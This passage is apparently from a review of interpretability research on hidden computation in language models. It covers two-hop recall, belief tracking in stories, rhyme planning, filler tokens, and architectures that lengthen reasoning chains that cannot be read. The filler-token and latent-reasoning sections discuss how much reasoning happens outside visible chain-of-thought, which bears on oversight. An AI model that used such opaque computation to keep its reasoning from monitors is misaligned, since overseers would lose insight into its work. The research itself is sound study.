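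They then looked for the two names in the residual stream. They copied a vector into an unrelated prompt that gets the model to describe whatever it receives, and checked whether the description named the right person. For questions the models answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable. The last column covers a different set of questions and a repair called back-patching, explained below.

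| Model | Layers | Lennon, at "Imagine" | Ono, at the last token | Failures that back-patching the last token could repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

The method found the intermediate name (Lennon, here) in only 46% to 75% of the correct cases and the final answer in 71% to 86%. But in every model, the song's column resolves the performer in fairly low layers, and the answer appears in the last column in higher layers. In between, information has to travel from the song's column to the last one. Biran and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between the two columns for seven layers at a time and by decoding what arrived. At least one of their tests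 detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of the correct cases, mostly in the middle layers.

This leaves the last column with few remaining layers. If "Lennon" reaches that column at layer 20, the column has already passed the lower and middle layers, where the network adds most facts about a name. The remaining layers may not contain the fact about Lennon's wife.

To test this idea, they took questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. They copied the residual stream from a high layer back into the same column at a lower layer and let the run continue, so the column went through some of its layers a second time. This back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on whether they patched the song's column or the last one.

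Those percentages are upper limits, because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer, and a 40-layer model has hundreds of pairs. Nobody knows beforehand which pair will work, and Biran and colleagues say that letting the model write out its reasoning would do far better in practice. Still, luck alone seldom produces the right person's name, so a good share of these failures must come from a shortage of usable layers rather than missing knowledge. The timing evidence is more mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared at a later layer in failed cases than in correct ones (three layers later in LLaMA 3 8B). In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier.

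Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar two-step route in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a shortcut that goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

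It is unclear whether the performer step is pre-caching. The token after "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" is probably "is", and predicting it doesn't require Lennon. But a song is closely associated with its performer, and many texts continue "Imagine" with "by John Lennon". The model may recall Lennon because it recalls common associations at the end of every name.

### Pointers in a story

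In stories, a model also has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which, for example, Bob fills an opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, most closely, and also reported results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 405-billion-parameter Llama.

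Their explanation works like pointers in a computer program. The network gives each character, container and drink a label for its place in the order, such as "second character". It copies the labels of a character and container into the column of the drink that goes with them, where they act as an address. When a question comes, the last column collects the labels of the character and container that the question names. These form a query, which matches the address and retrieves the drink's label. The last column then uses that label to fetch the drink itself. In Llama-3-70B, the stages happen at these layers:

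| Layers | Position | What the residual stream holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their order labels |
| 33–38 | Each drink in the story | Labels of its character and container, plus its own |
| By 34 | Last token | Labels of the character and container in the question |
| 34–52 | Last token | Label of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The drink, for example "coffee" |

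The best evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. Suppose the right answer to the original story is "coffee", its second drink. The researchers wrote another story with different drinks and the characters in reverse order, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the last column's residual stream from that story into the original run. Copying above layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Copying between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was the answer to neither story but was the first drink in the original. So at those layers, the last column holds something like "the first drink", and the model has not yet looked up which drink that is.

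They also swapped the residual streams at the two drinks' token positions, using a version of the story with its sentences in the opposite order. At layers 33 to 38, this made the model give the wrong character's drink. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results give little evidence about how it fails.

When a story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model does a further lookup to bring in the information about Carla. The sentence about who can see whom carries a label between layers 10 and 23, the only range where swapping that sentence's activations alone changes the answer. The question's columns hold the result after layer 31, and swapping them alone changes the answer only there. In the layers between these ranges, the answer changes only when both are swapped, as you would expect if a query in one place has to match a key in the other.

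Prakash and colleagues suggest that a network processes a story before the question appears, so it helps to store addresses next to information that might be useful later. This pre-caching explanation is plausible because the token after "coffee" is probably a full stop, and knowing that the coffee belongs to Carla doesn't help to predict it. But they studied trained models, so the explanation is a guess about training. Order labels probably also help with predictions at other tokens, such as who acts next, and shared weights would then produce the labels at the drink tokens too. The evidence leans towards pre-caching but is not conclusive.

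### Rhymes at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

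The last word changed when the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at the newline, but not when they did so at other tokens. The features also influenced the words before the last one. For instance, the "rabbit" features promoted "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

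"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for planned rhyme words in only about half of the poems examined. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans. The method replaces the network's feedforward blocks with a more readable approximation, and the paper says it gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because its weights aren't public.

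In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream over many lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a large effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

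They conclude that planning is universal in models of this size, while Ma and Rui conclude that only one of their models, Gemma 3 27B, has an active planning site at the newline. The two groups mostly agree on what happens but differ on what counts as planning. Changing the representation of the word "sick" into something more like "pain" would change the rhyme even in a model that chooses its last word only when it reaches that position, because the model would read back a different sound to rhyme with.

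Maar and colleagues have evidence that the words in between change too. They deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model fill in the last word again. It still tended to produce the intended rhyme, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it. This shows preparation within the second line, but it doesn't show that the model prepared anything at the newline, since every column in the second line can attend directly to the rhyme word in the first.

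The most informative result on reuse comes from Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui replaced the model's residual stream at one position with the stream from a couplet with a different rhyme. Below about layer 30, doing this at the last word of the first line could switch completions to the other rhyme, while doing it at the newline had little effect. Above that layer, the effect shifted away from the last word to the newline, and patching the newline at layer 33 moved 63% of completions to the other rhyme. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

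They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy rhyme information from the word to the newline. Replacing the outputs of one, two or three of these heads had almost no effect, but replacing all five changed 46% of the completions. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion, later token positions kept reading from the rhyme word itself at every layer.

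Maar and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 9B reads back a stored rhyme when it writes the second line of a couplet. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the rhyme word and the newline from every token of the second line, but they contribute much to the prediction only at certain tokens, usually near the end. In four example couplets, changing just these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering at the newline.

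Choosing a rhyme at the newline is a good candidate for pre-caching in Haiku and Gemma 3 27B. The token after the newline is something like "His", which barely depends on the rhyme. The models most likely learned to choose "rabbit" this early because it helps predict later words, although nobody has tested this in training. In models that go back to the rhyme word instead, it is less clear that they prepare anything. The network has to represent that word anyway, and if the representation already includes the word's sound, the sound is a breadcrumb.

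Maar and colleagues also asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered each model towards the other noun at the question mark. All 23 models then changed their choice between "a" and "an". Like the plan for "accountant" in the Qwen-3 models, this isn't clear evidence of pre-caching, because the article comes at or near the start of the answer, soon after the question mark.

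### Links between quantities, worked out before the question

The clearest candidate for pre-caching comes from an experiment on school math problems, although it relies on probes. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on synthetic word problems. Each problem describes up to 20 quantities (28 in a harder version) in sentences such as "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13". Many quantities depend on others, and the sentences come in random order. The question normally comes last, followed by a written solution. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

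The training solutions include only the steps needed for the answer. For example, if the problem is to find Y given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, the solution includes steps for X and Y but not E. The model solved 99% of new problems and almost never wrote an unnecessary step, so it must have some way to tell which quantities are needed before it starts writing.

Ye and colleagues probed for this. At the end of the question, their probes could identify which quantities the answer needed. More surprisingly, at the end of the problem statement, before the question was asked, the probes could identify whether any quantity depended on any other, directly or through a chain. This worked even for quantities the answer didn't need, where the probes were right about 99% of the time for both linked and unlinked pairs.

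Before it reads the question, the model has the network of links but not the numbers. The researchers probed for numerical values only while the model was writing its solution, when it works them out one at a time.

This looks like pre-caching because the links help little with predicting the next word while the model reads the randomly ordered sentences. They are most useful for choosing the steps of the solution, which can be hundreds of tokens away. Because the question comes after these sentences, the model also has to compute links that turn out not to matter.

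The most serious of three reasons for caution is that the network may have worked out the dependencies only when it was probed. To test whether A depends on B, Ye and colleagues cut off the text at the end of the problem, appended the names of A and B, and ran the network on the result. They then read the answer from the top layer at the end of the added text. The added columns go through all 12 layers, so the network could compute the dependency there by attending to the problem's sentences. The same probes did much worse on a network with random weights, which shows that the ability comes from training, but not that the model had worked out the dependencies before the names were added. A stronger test would be to replace the stored state of the problem's columns and check whether the written solution changed.

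The links may also help with the current prediction more than they seem to. No quantity can depend on itself, even through a chain of other quantities, so a model that has the links so far can rule out some ways of finishing a sentence. The choice of question isn't random either. Ye and colleagues note that swapping in a different question afterwards greatly changes the distribution of problems, so a model with the links might guess which quantity the question will name. The links would then partly be breadcrumbs.

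Finally, Ye and colleagues trained other models with the question placed before the problem, so these models had the question available from the start. Links between irrelevant quantities could still be read out at the end of the problem with at least 97.8% accuracy. Circuit sharing would explain this, since the weights that link relevant quantities also run on irrelevant ones. The random order of the sentences would also explain it, because a quantity that looks irrelevant can become relevant later.

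The model's mistakes give some indirect support for the idea that it uses these representations. With the swapped questions, it sometimes wrote unnecessary steps. The probe for "needed for the answer" was right about 90% of the time or more over all quantities in such problems, but only 17% to 49% of the time for the quantities that the model wrote down unnecessarily. So before the model began writing its solution, its internal state often already represented those quantities as needed. This correlation doesn't prove that the representation caused the unnecessary steps.

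The same experiments support the limit on serial depth. A model with 16 layers and a 576-number stream solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and a 1,920-number stream, even though the wider model was about twice as large.

### The coming answer at the end of the prompt

Models might also prepare for a whole response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small probes on the residual stream at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining itself, whether its answer would be correct, and whether it would correctly agree or disagree with a statement.

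Probes could predict all six properties to some degree in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and they kept some of their accuracy on other datasets for the same task. Length and number of steps were easiest to read from the middle layers, while the animal and the chosen option appeared in later ones. Probes were more accurate on instruction-tuned models than on base versions, and on larger models than on smaller ones within a family. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

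Dong and colleagues describe these results as planning, but they did not intervene on the representations, and they say that whether the representations influence the response remains to be investigated. A probe can succeed without any plan, because the prompt contains a lot of information about the answer. A hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one, and "why are oceans important?" calls for a longer reply than a request for a date. If a model represents a problem's difficulty as part of understanding it, a probe can use that to predict the number of steps. The comparison with random guessing doesn't rule this out.

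The results during generation are also ambiguous. When Dong and colleagues applied their probes for the animal and for correctness at later points in the response, accuracy fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as strong planning at the start followed by a more local phase. But the end-of-prompt column stays in the KV cache, so later columns could read a plan from there without keeping a copy in their own streams. The dip is therefore compatible with either a plan that stays in use or no plan.

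This case is undecided, and breadcrumbs could explain most of it. The first token of a response depends on what kind of response it is, so even myopic training would reward the model for working out at the end of the prompt that a problem is long, or that a story calls for an animal. The multiple-choice result is the hardest to explain this way, because the model gives its chosen option after an explanation, and the choice has little effect on the explanation's first word. Steering the model's choice at the end of the prompt, as Maar and colleagues did with nouns, would show whether the explanation changes to fit it.

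## Filler tokens and computation at positions without content

When a probe finds a rhyme or a fact in the column of a real word, it is hard to tell what the feature is for, because that column is also used to predict the next token. Filler tokens remove most of this ambiguity. These tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, are placed between a question and its answer and are the same for every question. In most of the experiments below, the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

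Filler tokens add positions but no information. In a 61-layer model, 100 dots add about 6,100 cells to the grid, and predicting that one dot follows another uses very few of them. If the model answers more questions correctly with the dots, it probably did some of the computation for those answers in the extra columns. Partial results in those columns can't be breadcrumbs, because nothing about the question helps to predict the next dot, so they must come from pre-caching or circuit sharing.

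But filler also has effects unrelated to extra computation. It takes up some of the attention that would otherwise go to real tokens, moves the answer to a later position, and may push the model into a different way of responding. A gain in accuracy alone doesn't rule out these effects as the cause.

### Small models that learn to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman note in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler tokens on common question-answering and maths tests. The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM to find out whether transformers can't use filler or just hadn't learned to.

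The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, where 10 and 20 also count as zero. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

Dots make this puzzle easy to solve in parallel. The column at each dot attends to two of the strings and adds them. In the next layer, it checks whether any third string cancels the sum, and the answer column then checks whether there was a match at any dot. The network can add all 66 pairs from a list of 12 strings in the same layer, so a longer list needs more columns but not more layers.

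On puzzles with 12 strings of three digits, the model got 100% right with filler and 66% without, which is close to guessing. Too little training doesn't explain the gap, because the model without filler trained for 25 passes through the data and the model with filler for five. To check that the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model, retrained only its last attention layer, and gave it fewer dots. It reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

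The model learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of its training examples had the sums of the pairs written out where the dots would otherwise be. A model that trained on dots alone did no better than one without filler. Other models' training data included written solutions in which each step depended on the previous result, and in eight of nine runs they didn't learn to use dots either. A column at a dot can't use the finished result of the dot before it, so it can't imitate a step-by-step solution.

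A second puzzle is closer to the situation where a question follows a long text. The model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the digits in the list were all shifted, and only the last token of the input gave the shift, so the columns for the list couldn't do the work in advance. After that token, the filler repeated the shifted list with dots in between. Accuracy was 93.6% with this filler, 78.7% with no extra tokens, and 95.1% with the unshifted values written out. Each figure is the best of five runs, and results varied a lot between runs.

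London and Kanade prove that adding pause tokens increases what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones when given pause tokens, but appeared unable to learn this without them.

### Gains in large models

By late 2025, some large models benefited from filler without any training for it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, with ten worked examples in the same format in each prompt. Counting from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and stating the problem five times had the same effect. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the test used many problems and the same ones in each condition.

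| Model | Nothing added | Count to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

These gains are modest compared with those from written reasoning, which let Opus 4.5 solve about 91% of the same problems. Filler helped it more on generated arithmetic with six to eight numbers, raising accuracy from 47% to 59%. Too much filler reduced this gain, and accuracy fell back to 55.5% when the filler counted to 1,000. For Opus 4.5, dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting.

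A commenter suggested that the gain might come from the prompt signaling that a correct answer was expected, so Greenblatt tried different wordings on Opus 4.5. Telling the model to expect filler but including none gave 45.8%, about the same as the plain prompt. Including filler without explaining it gave 50.4%, so the gain evidently comes from the tokens themselves.

Repeating the problem is a less clean test than adding filler because it gives the positions new information. The causal mask stops positions in the first copy from attending to anything that comes later, such as the question at the end of a passage. Every position in the second copy can attend to the whole problem. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested both methods on seven models in February and March 2025. Doubling the prompt improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations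 of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help.

Repetition helped more when multiple-choice options came before the question, as you would expect if the second copy lets the model process the options again with the question available. In one artificial test, the model had to give the 25th of 50 names. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% right with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two, probably because the columns for the names in the first copy were computed without the information that position in the list would matter.

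So a gain from repeats doesn't show how much models can do with positions that have no content. In the table, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2 gain more from repeats than from filler, and for Qwen3-235B the filler gain is too small to distinguish from noise.

### What DeepSeek V3 computes at the dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models processed filler. Both are mixtures of experts with more than 30 billion active parameters per token. The tasks have intermediate values that the researchers could look for:

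| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Recall two numbers and add | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name, give one letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

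The equations give the largest gain and need no outside facts. A typical problem defines five variables with nonsense names, such as bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, and asks for 2cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring the irrelevant variables. Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version because it did badly on the original.

The answer column attends less to the question when there is filler. With or without filler, it spends 70% to 90% of its attention on the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that falls to 3% or 4%, while 13% goes to the filler if there are 10 dots and 18% if there are 100. The dots attend to the question and to one another, so information from the question now reaches the answer largely through the filler.

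Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every filler position in the upper half of the network's layers. After subtracting the average over many problems, they summed each token's scores across these positions and layers. For equations that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the five highest-scoring numbers included the value of the queried variable (79 in the example) 95% of the time, the next step (158) 86% of the time, and the final answer 65% of the time. They included the starting value, 50, only 22% of the time, although it appears in the prompt. The dots therefore hold computed results more than copies of the question. A problem's values appeared in another problem's top five less than 2% of the time.

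In the two-fact additions, the first atomic number was most readable in the first few filler positions, the second further along, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model gave a wrong answer, the two atomic numbers were usually still readable but the correct sum was not. The presence of both numbers suggests that the model recalled them correctly but failed to add them. The missing sum is weaker evidence of this because it partly follows from the answer being wrong.

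The values could be present without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues transplanted parts of the KV cache. They ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of problems, each with 100 dots, that had the same number to add but different facts to recall. They then replaced the keys and values at the first problem's filler positions with those from the second, and measured the rank of the second problem's answer among all possible next tokens. Over 500 pairs, its average rank rose from 96 to 11. For the systems of equations, where the model has to compute the value at the dots rather than recall it, the average rank rose from 236 to 15 over 409 pairs.

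These results show that the filler carries information about the particular problem and that the answer column uses it. But the model gave the donor's answer in only 13% of the recall pairs and 6% of the equation pairs. More often, the transplant disrupted the original answer without producing the donor's. One likely reason is that the original question stays in the cache, where the answer column can still read it.

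A more selective transplant tested whether different dots do different parts of the computation. With 50 dots, the first atomic number was easiest to read out from DeepSeek V3 at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Replacing only those 12 gave 93% of the effect of replacing all 53, while replacing the other 41 had little effect.

### More columns at the same depth

Brauer and colleagues also compared how DeepSeek V3 solves the equations without filler, with 25 dots, and with written reasoning, using 500 problems for each. Without filler, the steps appear in the answer column, with the starting values in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots, the steps appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread over many columns. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it down.

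This pattern follows from the bound of $L$ layers, because a dot is the same token for every problem and can't carry a result back to the bottom of the stack. He and colleagues class filler and pause tokens with answering directly, because all the extra work happens inside one pass through the stack.

The researchers based the comparison on heatmaps of a single task, and they say they aren't making a quantitative claim that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms. The logit lens also shows only when a value becomes readable as an output token, which may be well after the network has computed it. Still, the result fits the theory, and so do the two-fact additions, where the two atomic numbers were most readable at layers 50 and 51, in different columns, and their sum was most readable at layer 59.

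So filler can't have given DeepSeek V3 a longer chain of steps, yet it nearly doubled the number of equations the model solved. The chain must already have fitted into 61 layers, since the model solved 31% of the equations without filler. Perhaps a single column can't reliably pick out the right variables and do the arithmetic at the same time. With more columns, one could look up a constant while another works out a value, or several could repeat the same step so that a single error matters less. Nobody has tested which of these happens.

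This also helps to explain why filler works on problems that look sequential. Greenblatt points out that maths problems are rather serial compared with other mental work, and that filler helps with them although it can't remove the limit on the number of layers. Filler can help as long as the chain of steps fits within the layers and something else is limiting the model. The same may apply to Biran and colleagues' two-step questions, where the model often retrieved the first fact in too late a layer. Filler might let the model retrieve that fact in an earlier layer.

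DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no special training with filler, so circuit sharing is a natural explanation for their computation at the dots. The weights that would compute the answer at the answer position also run at each dot after the question, and the worked examples make it clear that an answer is coming. That would explain why the models go through the same steps at the dots as in an ordinary answer column. Pre-caching could contribute too, because ordinary training rewards models for using uninformative positions to prepare for later ones. Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 models, for example, used extra padding in multiplication problems only if their training had included this reward.

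### Gains that can't be work on the question

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) present a less tidy picture. They tested 13 models, and on some of them they compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, animal names, US states and random tokens. This table shows the effect of counting from 1 to 100 on some of the models, with ten worked examples in the prompt:

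| Model | Arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The largest gain in their data, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. That model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those responses, which may have left mostly easy problems. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic right without filler, so this test can't measure a gain for that model.

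The choice of filler mattered a lot for Qwen3-235B, which suggests that filler does more than add room for computation. The effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. The kinds of filler that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no worked examples, such as random numbers and digits of pi, helped most when it had five or ten. In Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut multiplication accuracy from 91% to almost zero, but the model had switched from short answers to very long ones, so the drop is weak evidence about its ability to multiply.

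Baherwani and colleagues also looked for question-specific work inside Qwen3-235B, on a task that asks how many variables a piece of code assigns. Animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers on this task. Probes on the filler columns predicted the correct answer 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56% for a prompt without filler and 20% for guessing. Copying the residual streams from the animal names into the Fibonacci run recovered over 90% of the accuracy difference in layers 0 to 30, but lowered accuracy from layer 70 up. So where filler helps on this task, its columns contain some information about the answer, although the useful difference between the two kinds of filler starts in the lower layers.

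One multiplication experiment blocked the filler columns from attending to anything before them. With no worked examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of problems right without filler, 60.9% with counting filler, and 60.7% with counting filler and the block. The gain remained even though the blocked filler columns couldn't read the question and so couldn't have worked on it. The gain is small for a test of 1,000 problems, but the model's log-probability for the correct answer also rose by about the same amount with and without the block (0.64 and 0.63).

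Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, describe how this could happen. They placed long runs of slashes before the question, where the causal mask prevents any work on it, and accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points in six models. Their explanation starts from the softmax. Write $s_{t,j}$ for the score that column $t$ gives to column $j$. With filler in the context, the output of an attention head becomes

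$$o'_t=\lambda_t\,o_t+b_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{real}}e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{real}}e^{s_{t,j}}+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{filler}}e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

where $o_t$ is the output without filler and $b_t$ is the weighted sum of the filler's value vectors. The filler shrinks the contribution of the real tokens by the factor $\lambda_t$ and adds a vector $b_t$ of its own. In the first layer, the filler's value vectors are nearly identical, so $b_t$ pushes every column in about the same direction.

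Shi and colleagues found that this shift leaves fewer neurons close to zero in the first feedforward block. When they pushed near-zero activations outwards directly, with no extra tokens, accuracy improved by a similar amount. Extra computation at filler positions can't explain this method's gain, because it adds no positions.

### Separating computation from shifted attention

The formula for $o'_t$ can also distinguish the two explanations. If the filler columns compute something about the question, their value vectors vary with the question, and $b_t$ carries the result to the answer column. If filler only shifts attention, the value vectors can be the same for every question, and the gain comes from $\lambda_t$ and a roughly constant $b_t$.

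The simplest test is to put the filler before the question, where it still takes up attention but can't depend on the question. For Opus 4.5 on multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues got 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with the word "pause" repeated after the question, and 73.4% with the same filler before it. Filler before the question gave no gain on arithmetic, and Brauer and colleagues also found none on their tasks. These results favour the explanation that the model uses the filler positions for computation, but the comparison is imperfect because filler at the start also affects how the model processes the text at every position in the question.

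Blocking attention from the filler to the question avoids that problem because every token keeps its position. It could also be informative to replace the filler's keys and values with those from an unrelated question, or with an average over many questions. If accuracy then fell to the level without filler, the gain would have come from question-specific results, and if it stayed up, from the mere presence of the tokens. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 were close to this test, but they measured how far the donor's answer rose and how often the model's answer changed, not how much of the accuracy gain remained.

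A longer 3SUM list has more pairs to add, so a model that uses the dots for computation should need more of them. If the dots only shifted attention, there would be no reason to expect the best number of dots to grow with the number of independent sub-problems.

There is strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses filler tokens for computation when it solves systems of equations. The filler positions held values specific to the question, replacing those values changed the answers, and filler placed before the question had no effect. For multiplication without worked examples in Qwen3-235B, a shift in attention or position is a more likely explanation for the gain than extra computation. These findings don't conflict, because the models and tasks differ, and both mechanisms could operate in the same model. A gain from filler in a new model therefore needs at least one of these checks before it counts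 as extra computation.

### Training for filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They trained on the answer tokens alone, but the gradient from each answer still flowed back through the filler columns, which is the same kind of signal that trains a model to pre-cache. The model got better at multiplication, and when it could choose its own filler, it quickly developed preferences for certain kinds. But after training, it scored 73.6% on 10,000 test problems with filler and 73.2% without, a difference well within the noise.

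Training the model to imitate filler sequences written by Claude Opus 4.5 also improved its accuracy, but by the same amount with and without filler. The researchers expected this because the useful computation in Opus 4.5 happens in its internal states, so the tokens contain nothing of it to imitate. The reinforcement learning result is more surprising, although it comes from one model and a 114-step training run.

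## Architectures in which earlier tokens can lengthen the chain

In a standard transformer, extra tokens add work but no depth, because every arrow in the grid goes up one row. Several newer designs add arrows that run sideways within a row or back down to a lower one. A chain of dependent steps can then pass through one column after another, so its length can grow with the number of tokens.

The table shows the difference for a hypothetical 28-layer model that generates 1,000 tokens, or 1,000 hidden steps if it doesn't write out tokens. The last column counts the layers in the longest chain without a readable token in between.

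| Design | What a column can read from earlier ones | Longest opaque chain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Results from lower layers | 28 |
| Recurrent blocks | Also the same layer's result, one position back | 1,027 |
| Hidden states fed back as input | Also the top layer's output, from layer 1 up | 28,000 |
| Ten loops, each with its own cache | Results from lower layers of the same loop, or from earlier loops | 280 |
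| Ten loops sharing five cache slots | Also, in loops 1 to 5, results from loops 6 to 10 | 140,140 |
| Text diffusion in 48 steps | Everything from the step before | 28 or 1,344, depending on what counts as readable |

### Recurrent blocks

At each token, a recurrent block computes a new state from the old one and the current input, then passes it to the next column. Attention can skip any number of columns in one step, but a recurrent state has to go through each in turn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw this as a path that still goes only up or right, but each step to the right now adds to its length. A path takes at most $L$ steps up and $T$ to the right, and each step adds about $\log D$ operations, where $D$ is the length of the activation vectors. The depth is therefore of order $(L+T)\log D$, compared with $L(\log T+\log D)$ for a standard transformer.

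Some recurrent blocks can be computed in far fewer sequential steps than one per token. Mamba, a state-space design, updates its state by multiplying the old one by a matrix and adding a term for the new input. A parallel circuit can combine these updates in pairs, like the eight numbers earlier, and reach the final state in about $\log T$ rounds. Opaque serial depth is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size, so Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only a moderate increase over a transformer. They also put DeltaNets, a related design used in the open model Kimi-K3, in this group, with a somewhat larger overhead. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token, and no general shortcut of this kind is known for them.

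### Hidden states as input

Latent chain of thought replaces written tokens with hidden states. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden state from each step into the bottom layer at the next. With $T_{\text{cot}}$ hidden steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a depth of order $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T+\log D)$. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 hidden steps instead of writing 1,000 tokens, its chain of more than 11 million operations would be entirely opaque. This assumes nobody can read the hidden states, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that the logit lens might make some of them readable.

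Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token and feed the hidden state back alongside it. The input to the next column is

$$u_t=(W^H h_{t-1})\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

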